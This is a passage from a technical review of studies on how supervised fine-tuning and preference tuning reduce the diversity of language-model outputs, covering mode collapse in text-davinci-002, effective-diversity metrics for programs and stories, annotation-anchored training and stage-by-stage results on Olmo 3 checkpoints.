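The Chat model's answers were more alike, but they were also far more helpful and, on the controversial questions, about eleven times as long. To find out what the Chat model left out, Lake and colleagues took one Chat answer and five base answers to each question and had GPT-4 rate how fully the Chat answer covered each base answer. Base answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful. One was a block of JSON, a data format that was no use to the person asking. The helpful base answers mostly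 repeated points that the Chat answer already made.

Lake and colleagues also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most base-model answers took one side, while most Chat answers presented both, consistently across samples. The researchers describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents several.

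The paper's case rests mainly on its coverage result, which has some weak points. One of its coverage measures is word overlap, which penalises short answers. If a base answer has 30 different word stems and a Chat answer has 200, the overlap can't exceed 0.15 even when the Chat answer contains all 30. Short answers are probably also less helpful, so low overlap would go with low helpfulness even if nothing was missing. GPT-4's coverage ratings avoid this problem because they only assess whether the Chat answer covers the base answer, not the reverse. However, GPT-4 also judged helpfulness, and it may have marked down a useful point that the base model made briefly or clumsily. Five samples at a temperature of 0.5 would also miss most of the base model's rarer answers, which tuning is most likely to remove.

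GPT-3.5 Turbo fits the explanation less well. Its answers to the controversial questions were about a quarter as long as the Chat model's, but they shared even more words with each other. So packing several views into one long answer is not the only way an assistant's answers become similar.

### Prompting a base model to imitate an assistant

The second row of the table comes from an untuned base model prompted with general instructions and three example questions with good answers. This prompt alone produced about a third of the rise in overlap on the controversial questions and more than half of it on the open-ended ones. Some of the loss of variety therefore seems to come from asking for helpful answers, whatever the method, although the longer answers may account for part of it.

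Lake and colleagues then tested how closely a prompted base model could match the Chat model. They replaced the human-written examples with answers by the Chat model, then chose examples that resembled the question at hand. The most successful prompt also included GPT-4's summary of the Chat model's own answer to that question. With this prompt, the base model's overlap with the Chat model reached 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 between two Chat answers to the same question. When GPT-4 compared content and format on 30 questions from each set, the base model's answers averaged 1.73 and 1.40 out of 2. Examples that more closely resembled the question also helped in tests with Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version.

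They conclude that tuning selects a useful part of what the base model could already do and adds little to it. The closest match is less impressive because the summary gave the base model the rough content of the answer. The scoring also seems generous, since it uses the closest of five imitations, while the Chat model's figures are averages over pairs. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a base model can write like an assistant, but it provides much less evidence about what the assistant can no longer write, which is the concern about lost variety.

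The comparison covers everything Meta did to turn the base model into an assistant, including SFT, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Lake and colleagues tested no open model larger than 7 billion parameters. They found no sign that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warned that this isn't evidence that assistants will handle diverse views well in high-stakes settings.

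### Counting only the programs that run

Shypula and colleagues wanted to exclude bad answers without using a language model as judge, so they chose programming, where software can check answers by running them. They took 108 competition problems and removed the task from each, leaving a description of the input, an example and the name of the function to write. A prompt might specify a list of datasets of four real numbers each and let the model decide what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt, or 3,456 in all, and the researchers repeated this with three prompt styles.

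A program is valid if it runs without error on every test input and returns something each time. The main score is

effective diversity = number of different valid programs / K

where K is the number of samples, here 32, and programs count as different if their outputs differ on any test input. Thirty-two copies of one working program score 1/32, and so do 31 crashes and one working program. The score doesn't reflect how different two programs are. A function that adds up a list and one that adds up the list and then adds 1 count as two, just as a sum and a sorting routine would.

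The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two sets of assistants built from each. One set came from Meta and the other from Tulu, an open project that released its checkpoints after SFT and after DPO, and for Llama 3.1 also after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is large. A positive figure means that the second group scored higher.

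| Comparison | Share valid | Effective diversity | Syntax | Wording | Embeddings | Different outputs, valid programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to DPO or RL | 1.34 | 1.29 | −1.45 | −0.77 | −2.29 | – |
| SFT to DPO or RL | 0.97 | 0.77 | −1.30 | −0.83 | −1.86 | −1.31 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.90 | −0.63 | −1.52 | −0.71 |
| SFT to RL | 3.19 | 2.49 | −2.43 | −1.20 | −2.29 | −3.12 |

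The tuned models look much less diverse on the plain metrics, which include failed programs where possible, but they score higher on effective diversity because their samples contain more distinct working programs. A study using embeddings alone would have reported a severe loss of diversity from the same samples.

The last column, however, shows that the tuned models' valid programs duplicated each other more than those of the SFT models did. Effective diversity rose because the share of valid programs grew enough to outweigh the duplication. Karouzos and colleagues later measured the two effects, the disappearance of bad answers and the growing similarity of good ones, separately in Olmo 3. Shypula and colleagues summarise their findings as a loss of diversity in form but not in content. Among valid programs, the pattern is closer to the reverse. The differences in syntax and wording between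 SFT and tuned models shrink to −0.32 and −0.05, neither statistically significant, while the difference in what the programs do is large.

Preference tuning in the strict sense may not have caused the gain. Effective diversity rose only slightly from SFT to DPO, and that rise could easily be chance (p = 0.27). It rose much more with reinforcement learning. Shypula and colleagues compared SFT models only with tuned models from the same project, so the reinforcement learning row rests on three Tulu 3 models, whose last training stage followed DPO and used verifiable rewards. Three prompt styles per model gave nine pairs. Diversity rose in all nine, which produced the lowest p-value their test can give for that many pairs (0.004), but three related models are a narrow basis for a general claim about RL.

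Larger models produced slightly more valid programs than smaller ones from the same family (d = 0.20) and had slightly higher effective diversity (0.26), with no loss of variety in syntax or wording. Programs can therefore improve without becoming more alike. The gains from model size were much smaller than those from post-training, however. Small models produced a greater number of distinct working programs per parameter, which matters to anyone generating training data on a budget.

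Shypula and colleagues also ran a version in which every program had to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers. This guards against a weakness of the open task, where returning the number 3 and returning the text "3" would count as different behaviour. The results were similar, with a d of 1.04 from SFT to DPO or RL.

### A flaw in the pairwise formula

Models differ in how many valid programs they write, so when Shypula and colleagues compared valid programs alone, they replaced the simple count with the average distance over all pairs. Their main text defines this distance as 0 for two invalid programs or two valid programs with the same outputs, and 1 for every other pair, including a valid program paired with an invalid one.

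The printed formula can give a set with failures the same score as a more varied set without any. If five of ten samples crash and the other five are the same working program, 25 of the 45 pairs match a crash with a working program. Each of these counts as fully different, so the set scores 25/45, or 0.56. Ten working programs in two groups of five identical copies also score 25/45, although this set has no failures and twice as many distinct working programs. The simple count gives the second set 0.2 and the first 0.1. If every valid program is identical and a share v of a large sample is valid, the printed formula gives about 2v(1 − v), which is highest when half the programs fail.

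The mistake seems to be in the printed definition and not in the findings, provided that the calculations followed the appendix. The appendix defines the distance as 0 whenever either program is invalid, which lowers the first set's score to 0 and leaves the second at 25/45. According to the appendix, most of the experiments use the simple count because every model wrote the same number of programs, and only the valid-only comparison needs pairs. The two definitions agree when a set has no invalid programs.

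### Stories, essays and ideas

Writing can't be tested by running it, as a program can, so Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge both quality and similarity. They describe 30 prompts, ten each for creative writing, argument and brainstorming. One version of effective diversity multiplies the difference between two texts by the quality of each, all scored from 0 to 1, so quality counts twice. If the quality of both texts rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the difference between them can fall by more than half without lowering the score.

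On the creative prompts, post-trained models scored higher than base models on this measure (d = 0.80), and models trained with DPO or RL scored higher than SFT models (0.62, p = 0.01), though neither DPO nor RL alone differed significantly from SFT. Without the quality terms, base models were far more diverse than post-trained ones (−3.21). Lexical diversity rose with post-training on these prompts but fell for programs.

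The raw scores published for the writing tasks don't show the gain over SFT. DPO raised effective diversity in six of twelve matched comparisons and lowered it in the other six, and RL raised it in four of nine. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model is typical. With the plain prompt, its average quality rose from 59 per cent after SFT to 91 per cent after RL, the average difference between texts fell from 60 to 25 per cent, and effective diversity barely changed, from 19.8 to 19.0. This is a large gain for a reader who wants one good story, but it may be a loss for someone who wants ten different ones. The combined score can't show whether the change is better overall, because it depends on how much lost variety the added quality is worth.

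Meta's assistants did worse, scoring below their own base models on effective diversity in ten of twelve comparisons and often receiving lower quality ratings too. Low ratings would be surprising for models trained to please users, so the prompts may not have suited these models.

### When people need the samples themselves

A single answer that covers several views can replace varied samples only for a reader who wants an overview. Suppose a researcher uses a model to simulate 100 survey respondents, of whom about 60 should say yes and 40 no. If the model answers all 100 times that both sides have good arguments, each answer may be excellent, but the researcher can't recover the proportions. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts at a problem, similarly helps only if the attempts don't all make the same mistake.

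A higher share of usable answers is a gain, but its value depends on how many samples people take and whether they can easily discard the failures. For example, one model might write valid programs 60 per cent of the time and choose evenly among 100 different ones, while another is valid 95 per cent of the time but has only 30 to choose from. The expected numbers of distinct working programs are as follows.

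| Samples | First model (60% valid, 100 programs) | Second model (95% valid, 30 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 32 | 17.5 | 19.3 |
| 100 | 45.2 | 28.8 |

In this invented example, the narrower model is still ahead at 32 samples, the number that Shypula and colleagues used. By 100 it has nearly run out of new programs, while the broader model has more than half of its range left. In general, a model with a higher success rate but a smaller range finds more new programs at first and then runs out sooner. In discussing model size, Shypula and colleagues ask whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner as the sample grows. When many programs are sampled, the diversity of the valid ones matters more than the success rate because a computer can easily discard the failures, whereas someone has to read the bad essays.

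The intended-behaviour argument is compatible with different purposes needing different answers. Users sometimes want several drafts to choose from, and what they want from the second draft depends on the first. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so a second copy of the best draft gets the same score as the first.

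## The view that the cause is fine-tuning data, not preferences

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before RLHF and can reduce a model's diversity on its own, though people often blame RLHF when a tuned model repeats itself. One of the best-known early cases of diversity loss turned out to involve a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. The case led some researchers to suspect that the loss comes from the examples models learn to imitate during fine-tuning.

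### The random number 97

In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a collection of odd behaviour in text-davinci-002. OpenAI had tuned this descendant of GPT-3 to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model strongly favoured 97. Other wordings sometimes changed the favourite to 33 or 42, typically with a probability of 10 to 70 per cent. If the prompt described someone reading out the roll of a fair die, the tuned model favoured the highest number.

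The habits went beyond numbers. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer, with many tokens at a probability above 99 per cent. When janus edited the reply partway through and let the model continue, the model often returned to the same closing sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it departed from the template. Tuning had therefore done more than lower the effective temperature, which a higher setting would have reversed.

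text-davinci-002 still gave varied responses to some prompts. When the prompt imitated a Python session printing a random number, the model spread its choices more evenly than davinci did. Its fixed habits appeared mostly with questions and instructions, the formats that its fine-tuning examples probably used. This fits the view that the fine-tuning data caused the habits, although janus also found one in a type of story that those examples are unlikely to have included.

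The post originally had RLHF in its title. Janus reasoned that pretraining rewards a model for staying as uncertain as the data warrant, whereas reinforcement learning is known to reduce entropy. Within two weeks, janus added a correction after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI later disclosed that it had used SFT on human-written answers and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained the next model, text-davinci-003, using RLHF with PPO.

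The correction changes the explanation but not the observations. janus also came to think that text-davinci-002 descended from another base model, code-davinci-002. That model's random numbers were much like davinci's, so the contrast between text-davinci-002 and its base model still holds. The post also describes two models that did go through RLHF, both trained much further than developers normally intend. One wrote every summary to the same template, including the misspelling "postponees". The other, trained to write positive text, steered every story towards a wedding party, according to an anecdote from the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. RLHF can evidently produce fixed patterns in a model's output, as can other kinds of training.

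### Comparing OpenAI's models

In March 2023 other researchers at Conjecture ran similar prompts on code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and measured the entropy of the next token. For an integer from 0 to 100, entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same number and about 6.7 bits if all 101 numbers are equally likely. The RLHF model didn't show the preference for 97. On a prompt asking for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, but text-davinci-002 tended not to reply with a number, which weakens the comparison. Across four other prompts, two from janus and two imitating a computer's command line, the base model was not consistently the most varied.

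The researchers also retried the story prompt, about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. janus had found it strange that text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave early. In the new test, the base model davinci did the same in six of ten completions, so the pattern may not have come from tuning. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes a base model's most likely outputs even more frequent.

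Their theoretical argument was that RLHF's KL penalty limits how far entropy can fall, while ordinary SFT has no such limit. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the penalty can't undo the narrowing from SFT and allows much more narrowing after it. Moving from a 50–50 split between two answers to 98–2 adds only about 0.6 to the KL term, which at a β of 0.05 is a penalty of about 0.03 units of reward. The researchers acknowledged that their bounds might be too loose to matter, and concluded only that they knew of no strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from fine-tuning.

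Critics replied that entropy per token can stay high while every sample means the same thing. The wedding stories, for example, might vary widely before they all reach the party. If a model chooses between two synonyms at each of 100 points in a story with a fixed plot, its samples have 100 bits of entropy. A model that picks one of 1,000 plots and always words each plot identically has only about 10 bits, yet its stories differ far more. Token entropy is a sensible measure for a single random number, but the results for numbers don't carry over to poems or stories. One critic found text-davinci-003 much worse than text-davinci-002 at varying its poetry, the reverse of the result for 97. The Conjecture researchers had tried using embeddings to compare whole completions, but gave up because similar texts had embeddings that were far apart.

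A later study of the same line of models, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024), collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, varying the gender, ethnicity, education and other traits of the author each model was to imitate. A topic-detection program found little repetition in davinci-instruct-beta, which had only instruction tuning, or in text-davinci-003, which also had RLHF. It found much more in gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had tuned further for conversation and which kept using the names Amara, Rachel and Mary regardless of the author it was imitating. Hamilton blames excessive alignment but can't say which stage was responsible. The study suggests that adding RLHF doesn't always make stories noticeably repetitive, at least across different prompts.

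### How imitation copies a narrow dataset

SFT trains a model q to minimize the average of −log q(y | x) over example answers y to prompts x. This average is lowest when q equals the distribution the examples came from. If 60 per cent of the suitable answers to a prompt are A and 40 per cent are B, the ideal model reproduces that split. Unlike RLHF with a small β, SFT has no built-in tendency to amplify the majority answer. But if nearly all the stories in the dataset are about kind young girls in cottages, nearly all the ideal model's stories will be too.

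Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate what an answer is about from how it is written:

P*(y | x) = ∫ R*(z | x) Q*(y | x, z) dz

Here z stands for the content of an answer, such as its topic, setting and characters. R* is the distribution of content in the fine-tuning data, and Q* describes how to write an answer once its content is chosen. Developers want the model to learn Q* so that it responds helpfully and fluently, but ordinary SFT also teaches it R*, which may be far narrower than the range of content in the pretraining data.

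If this view is right, models that fit their fine-tuning data more closely should produce less diverse output, and Springer and colleagues found that they did. Adding more fine-tuning examples also reduced diversity, because the model matched the same narrow data more closely. Fine-tuning on varied data can raise diversity, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found for models that imitated human answers.

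Their most direct test used SimpleStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-4o-mini and labelled by topic and persona. They built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and others covering 8, 12 or 23 personas. After standard SFT, the variety of a model's stories increased with the variety of its training set. The training method, the number of examples and the model that wrote them were the same, so the range of content must have caused the difference. However, a dataset limited to five topics is extreme, and the test doesn't show how much of an ordinary assistant's diversity loss comes from narrow training data.

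Fine-tuning datasets also usually contain just one answer to each prompt, even when many would do. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested this in board games, where several moves can be equally good. Standard SFT improved the models' play but removed more entropy than the gain in accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves per position preserved some of the variety at a similar level of play. This suggests that training on one answer per position leads a model to treat other good answers as wrong, though the games were small and most of the evidence comes from one family of models.

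### Fine-tuning without a preference stage

To test SFT separately, researchers need base models that haven't already been trained as assistants. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained three such models, each with 12 or 13 billion parameters, on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They measured lexical diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much answers to the same prompt overlap in words and phrases. Overlap rose from 9–12 to 22–25 on short stories and from 8–14 to 36–45 on short instructions. A language model judging quality also gave higher scores after SFT, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

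They propose two causes: SFT neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it makes the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. A training objective meant to counter both brought overlap on the stories back almost to the base models' level, with quality only slightly below that of standard SFT. Both methods used the same examples, so a dataset doesn't fully determine how much variety a model loses. It is less clear that the result supports the two proposed causes, because part of the new objective trains the model towards a flatter distribution, which would make its wording more varied whatever had caused the loss.

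Narrowing during SFT also affects problem-solving. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that as SFT raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in many attempts fell rapidly. Later reinforcement learning didn't restore it. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both the Think and Instruct lines of Olmo 3, although DPO removed much more in Instruct than in Think.

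Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. They then applied one pass of SFT on about 939,000 examples, with no preference tuning. To measure semantic diversity, they had each model write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labeled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of these labels.

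| Average entropy of story labels | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After standard SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

SFT clearly reduced the variety of content at every size. The loss was 1.38 for the smallest model, 1.83 for the middle one and 1.68 for the largest, which only partly supports the paper's conclusion that the loss grows with model size. The trend was clearer in released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters, where larger base models wrote more varied stories and larger instruct models wrote less varied ones. Prompts that explicitly asked for diversity narrowed the gap but didn't close it. These instruct models had been through other training besides SFT, so the trend can't be attributed to SFT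 alone.

### Annotation-anchored training

The last two rows of the table show the effect of a remedy that separates content from writing. During pretraining, Springer and colleagues place short tags before each passage that give details such as its topic, location and people. The model learns to write varied tags and then text that matches them. During SFT, each example answer also has tags, but the training loss leaves them out almost entirely, so the model learns how to answer without learning which content the examples favour. When someone later asks for a story, the model first generates tags, perhaps a location of Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, and then uses them to write the story, which is the only part treated as the answer.

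At 2.5 billion parameters, the method reduced the loss of entropy from 1.68 to 0.26, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a sixfold reduction. Average accuracy on nine standard tests stayed within about 1.4 points of standard SFT at every size. The largest model solved 36.4 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 35.4 per cent after standard SFT. The method also produced more diverse stories at a given level of judged quality.

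SFT can still change what content the model chooses when the tags are left out of the loss, because training on the answers changes the same weights. The smallest model's entropy fell from 8.51 after tagged pretraining to 7.87 after SFT, while the largest model's hardly changed. The tags also have to be present during generation to keep entropy high. Without them, it fell to between 6.26 and 7.01, close to its level after standard SFT.

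Developers can't easily add the method to an existing base model. At 1 billion parameters, a model with ordinary pretraining reached 7.06 when SFT included tags, against 7.67 for the full method. The model with ordinary pretraining also trained on the tags instead of leaving them out, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Tagging the pretraining data took about three days on eight GPUs, longer than the two days it took to pretrain the largest model, though larger models could reuse the tags. Because the experiments end with SFT, they don't show whether the recovered variety would remain after preference tuning.

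### Preferences inside the examples

The text-davinci-002 case is less clean than "SFT, not RLHF" suggests, because people's ratings decided which model outputs became training examples. If a model produces answer y with probability p(y), and labellers give it the top mark with probability a(y), the selected answers follow

p(y) × a(y) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with a(y) in place of exp(r(y)/β). Suppose two kinds of answer are equally common, but one gets the top mark 30 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Selection turns the 50–50 split into 60–40, and a model that imitates the selected answers learns the new proportions. If developers repeat the process with each new model's outputs, the split reaches 84–16 after four rounds. A single round is much gentler than RLHF with a small β, but it pushes in the same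 direction.

The selected outputs also came from a mix of models that OpenAI had trained, with few if any from base models. OpenAI hasn't said how it trained all of those models. If some were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies by training on their outputs. The Conjecture researchers thought this unlikely because text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, did not favor 97. But text-davinci-003 came out later, and the models that supplied the examples may have behaved differently.

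Ratings don't explain why the model favours 97 in particular. A labeller who sees one reply has no reason to rate 97 above 58, and can't tell that the model gives 97 most of the time. The habit could have come from an earlier model or from some accident of training, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

The same ambiguity affects newer experiments. Klypa and Cherednichenko studied SFT without preference tuning, but they used Alpaca, whose answers came from text-davinci-003, so their base models were imitating a model trained with RLHF. The SimpleStories test partly avoids this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote every story and only the range of topics or personas changed. It shows that the breadth of the data matters even when the source stays the same, but it doesn't explain why the data in ordinary use are narrow.

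*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on text from several different models preserved more of the variety in a model's output. This works only to the extent that the source models differ. If they all share the same preference-tuned habits, the combined data can still be narrow. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on unfiltered human answers and another on answers from a preference-tuned model, matching the two sets for quality and range of content. If the resulting models were equally varied, preferences would matter only because they lead to narrower data.

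## Which training stage loses variety, and how much is lost among correct answers

The Olmo 3 family comes close to such an experiment. Its developers released a checkpoint after every training stage and trained two lines of assistants with the same sequence of methods on different data. Karouzos and colleagues used these checkpoints to study which stage removes the variety and whether any loss remains once wrong answers are excluded. The three views disagree on both questions.

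### Thirteen checkpoints of one family

The researchers tested 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and six were checkpoints from the Think and Instruct lines, taken after SFT, DPO and RLVR in each line. The other six were "RL-Zero" models, which the Olmo team had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Every model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets, which covered summaries, programming, maths, general instructions, stories and contested values. The researchers deleted the reasoning that Think models write before answering and scored only the final answers.

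The table gives the change in SBERT diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 sets.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

SFT has the largest loss in both lines, but the Instruct row doesn't follow the order of training, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think line's SFT model. In training order, diversity fell to 38 per cent of the base model's after the Think line's SFT, rose to 62 per cent after Instruct's own SFT, then fell to 39 per cent after DPO and 34 per cent after RLVR. The second round of SFT increased diversity on 13 of the 15 sets. The first round used answers from two teacher models, while the second drew on more sources. This is good evidence that fine-tuning data matter, but it isn't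 conclusive, because the second dataset also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, and retraining a narrow model might restore some variety whatever the data.

DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, both in absolute terms and as a share of what remained (about 37 per cent against 11 per cent). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little to change in a model that has already narrowed, because both answers in a preference pair lie close to the model's usual output. But DPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the two answers in a pair don't become more alike when the model narrows. Differences in the training pairs may explain part of the gap, since Instruct's set added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

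DPO's effect also varies by task, which the averages don't show. It cut Instruct's diversity by 63 points on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program will output, and by 44 to 53 points on news summaries. On story prompts, DPO removed only 9 points, while SFT removed 49. On contested values, DPO removed 11 and SFT removed 65. For creative and opinion-related requests, most of the loss came before preference tuning in both lines.

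RLVR had small average effects, and about half of the Instruct line's loss at this stage comes from the school maths problems in GSM8K. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but most learned little. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think, and a judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, improved from 2 to 67 per cent on the programming problems in HumanEval. Its answers as a whole stayed as varied as the base model's, but its correct programs were slightly more alike than those of the final Instruct model (0.07 against 0.09 on SBERT), so training without preferences can evidently produce very similar correct answers too. Because the RL-Zero models never went through preference tuning,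 their high diversity scores do not show that preference tuning caused the losses in the other lines.

### Richer wording around the same content

The Think line's stories rose in EAD but fell in SBERT diversity. This can happen because EAD pools the words of all 16 stories. Sixteen polished stories about the same lighthouse keeper contain more distinct words than sixteen stories on unrelated subjects that each get stuck repeating one sentence.

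Repetition by the base model probably explains much of the rise. EAD rose most on the sets where the base model scored lowest, from 0.23–0.30 to 0.71–0.80 on stories, contested values and a set of real user requests. It fell on several sets where the base model started higher, such as GSM8K (0.45 to 0.32) and the Python tasks of MBPP (0.59 to 0.46). Sampling settings also contributed, since the base model scored 0.36 on stories instead of 0.23 at its recommended settings.

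In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) used prompts from the same public collection of story ideas. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and measured lexical diversity with a Vendi score calculated from n-gram counts. In all five model families tested, the instruct model's stories were less varied than the base model's in both wording and meaning, so post-training does not generally make wording richer.

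Switching to shared sampling settings lowered the base model's SBERT diversity by 11 per cent on average. It fell by 32 per cent on MBPP but rose by 10 per cent on one set of news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues didn't run the same check on the tuned models, so it isn't clear how much variety the tuned models would regain at a higher temperature.

### Answers without the reasoning

The Think models reason before they answer, which could itself make their answers more uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so the model went straight to its answer. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task and conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the model's weights, not the format.

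Their scores support this on most sets but not on summaries. For the final Think model, SBERT diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35. On two sets of news articles it rose from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17. Quality fell at the same time. On the first news set, the rate at which the judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries fell from 98 to 50 per cent, about the same as for the base model. The extra variety may therefore consist mostly of poor summaries. On the other sets diversity changed little, with a slight rise on stories and a fall on HumanEval, but accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems. The models had not learned to answer directly, so these results may not hold for a model trained to do so.

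### Variety among correct answers

Six of the sets have answers that software can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues calculated SBERT diversity over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones, using prompts with at least two correct answers. If tuning had only removed errors, the score for correct answers would stay the same. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

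| Set | All answers | Correct answers | Fall among correct answers | Share of total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 53% | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 52% | 70% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 45% | 65% |
| MBPP (Python tasks) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 70% | 62% |
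| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 40% | 60% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 26% | 10% |

Correct answers became more alike on every benchmark. Removing wrong answers explains nearly all of the lost variety on HumanEval, a good part of it on maths and very little on IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is partly harm and partly quality control, in proportions that depend on the task.

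The paper's published shares of real narrowing are lower than those in the table: about 83 per cent on IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent on maths, 38 per cent on MBPP and under 10 per cent on HumanEval. The difference matters most for MBPP, because it determines whether removed errors or real narrowing explains more of the loss. The MBPP scores imply that real narrowing accounts for 62 per cent of the loss for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think. The paper may have swapped the two shares, since Instruct's scores attribute exactly 38 per cent of the loss to removed errors.

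The two extreme cases, IFEval and HumanEval, need careful interpretation. IFEval counts an answer as correct if it obeys rules such as a word limit, so the filter keeps dull or muddled answers that follow the format. Some of the apparent narrowing there could still be the loss of bad writing. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its score for correct answers is based on at most 23 problems. The Instruct model's score covers nearly all 164, including harder problems that may allow more varied solutions.

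The base model's correct answers to maths problems were not very diverse to begin with. Their Vendi score on GSM8K was 1.7, equivalent to fewer than two distinct answers, and the tuned models scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable sets. Correct answers to a problem share the same final result, so they can differ only in how the model explains it. Think models might try several methods in their reasoning and still write up the result in much the same way, and these scores would not measure the variety in that reasoning.

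Applying the same filter to each training stage tests preference tuning more directly. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered diversity among correct answers by about 40 per cent on algebra, geometry and MBPP. It lowered diversity less on IFEval and HumanEval, and raised it on GSM8K. Accuracy on algebra and geometry fell slightly at this stage, so better answers can't explain the loss there. In the Think line, DPO changed diversity among correct answers much less. The earlier recovery during Instruct's SFT also appears among correct answers, whose diversity on algebra rose from 0.051 to 0.110, so more mistakes don't fully explain it.

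For programs, however, the result again depends on the measure. After DPO, Instruct's correct MBPP programs became more alike according to a code embedding model (0.179 to 0.118), but their syntax trees became more different (0.683 to 0.777). DPO may have varied the programs' structure while making them more similar in what they do or in surface features such as naming, but neither score establishes which of these similarities increased.

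### What majority voting gains

Repeated attempts help less when a model's answers are uniform. Majority voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0 to 80.4 per cent, but raised Think's only from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to near-identical answers, but Think also had little room to improve. Every model failed to produce a single correct answer on at least 3 per cent of the problems, so voting could have added at most four points to Think's accuracy.

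On algebra, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on maths both solved about 49 per cent of problems at the first attempt, which makes their diversity easier to compare. Voting raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the Think model and by 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse.

The gain from voting depends on how a model's mistakes are spread. Variety among correct answers can't directly cause it, because they all count as the same vote. Suppose a model is right half the time. If it solves the same half of the problems on every attempt, voting changes nothing. If it has an even chance on each problem and its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers, voting will produce the right answer to nearly every problem. Varied solutions probably indicate that a model is closer to the second case.

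Extra attempts also helped Instruct more than Think. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7 per cent of problems on the first attempt and Instruct 81.2, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2 per cent and Think 95.7. This is consistent with the code embeddings and syntax trees, which show more variety among Instruct's correct programs. General-purpose SBERT scores would not have predicted it, since they show slightly more variety in Think's programs.

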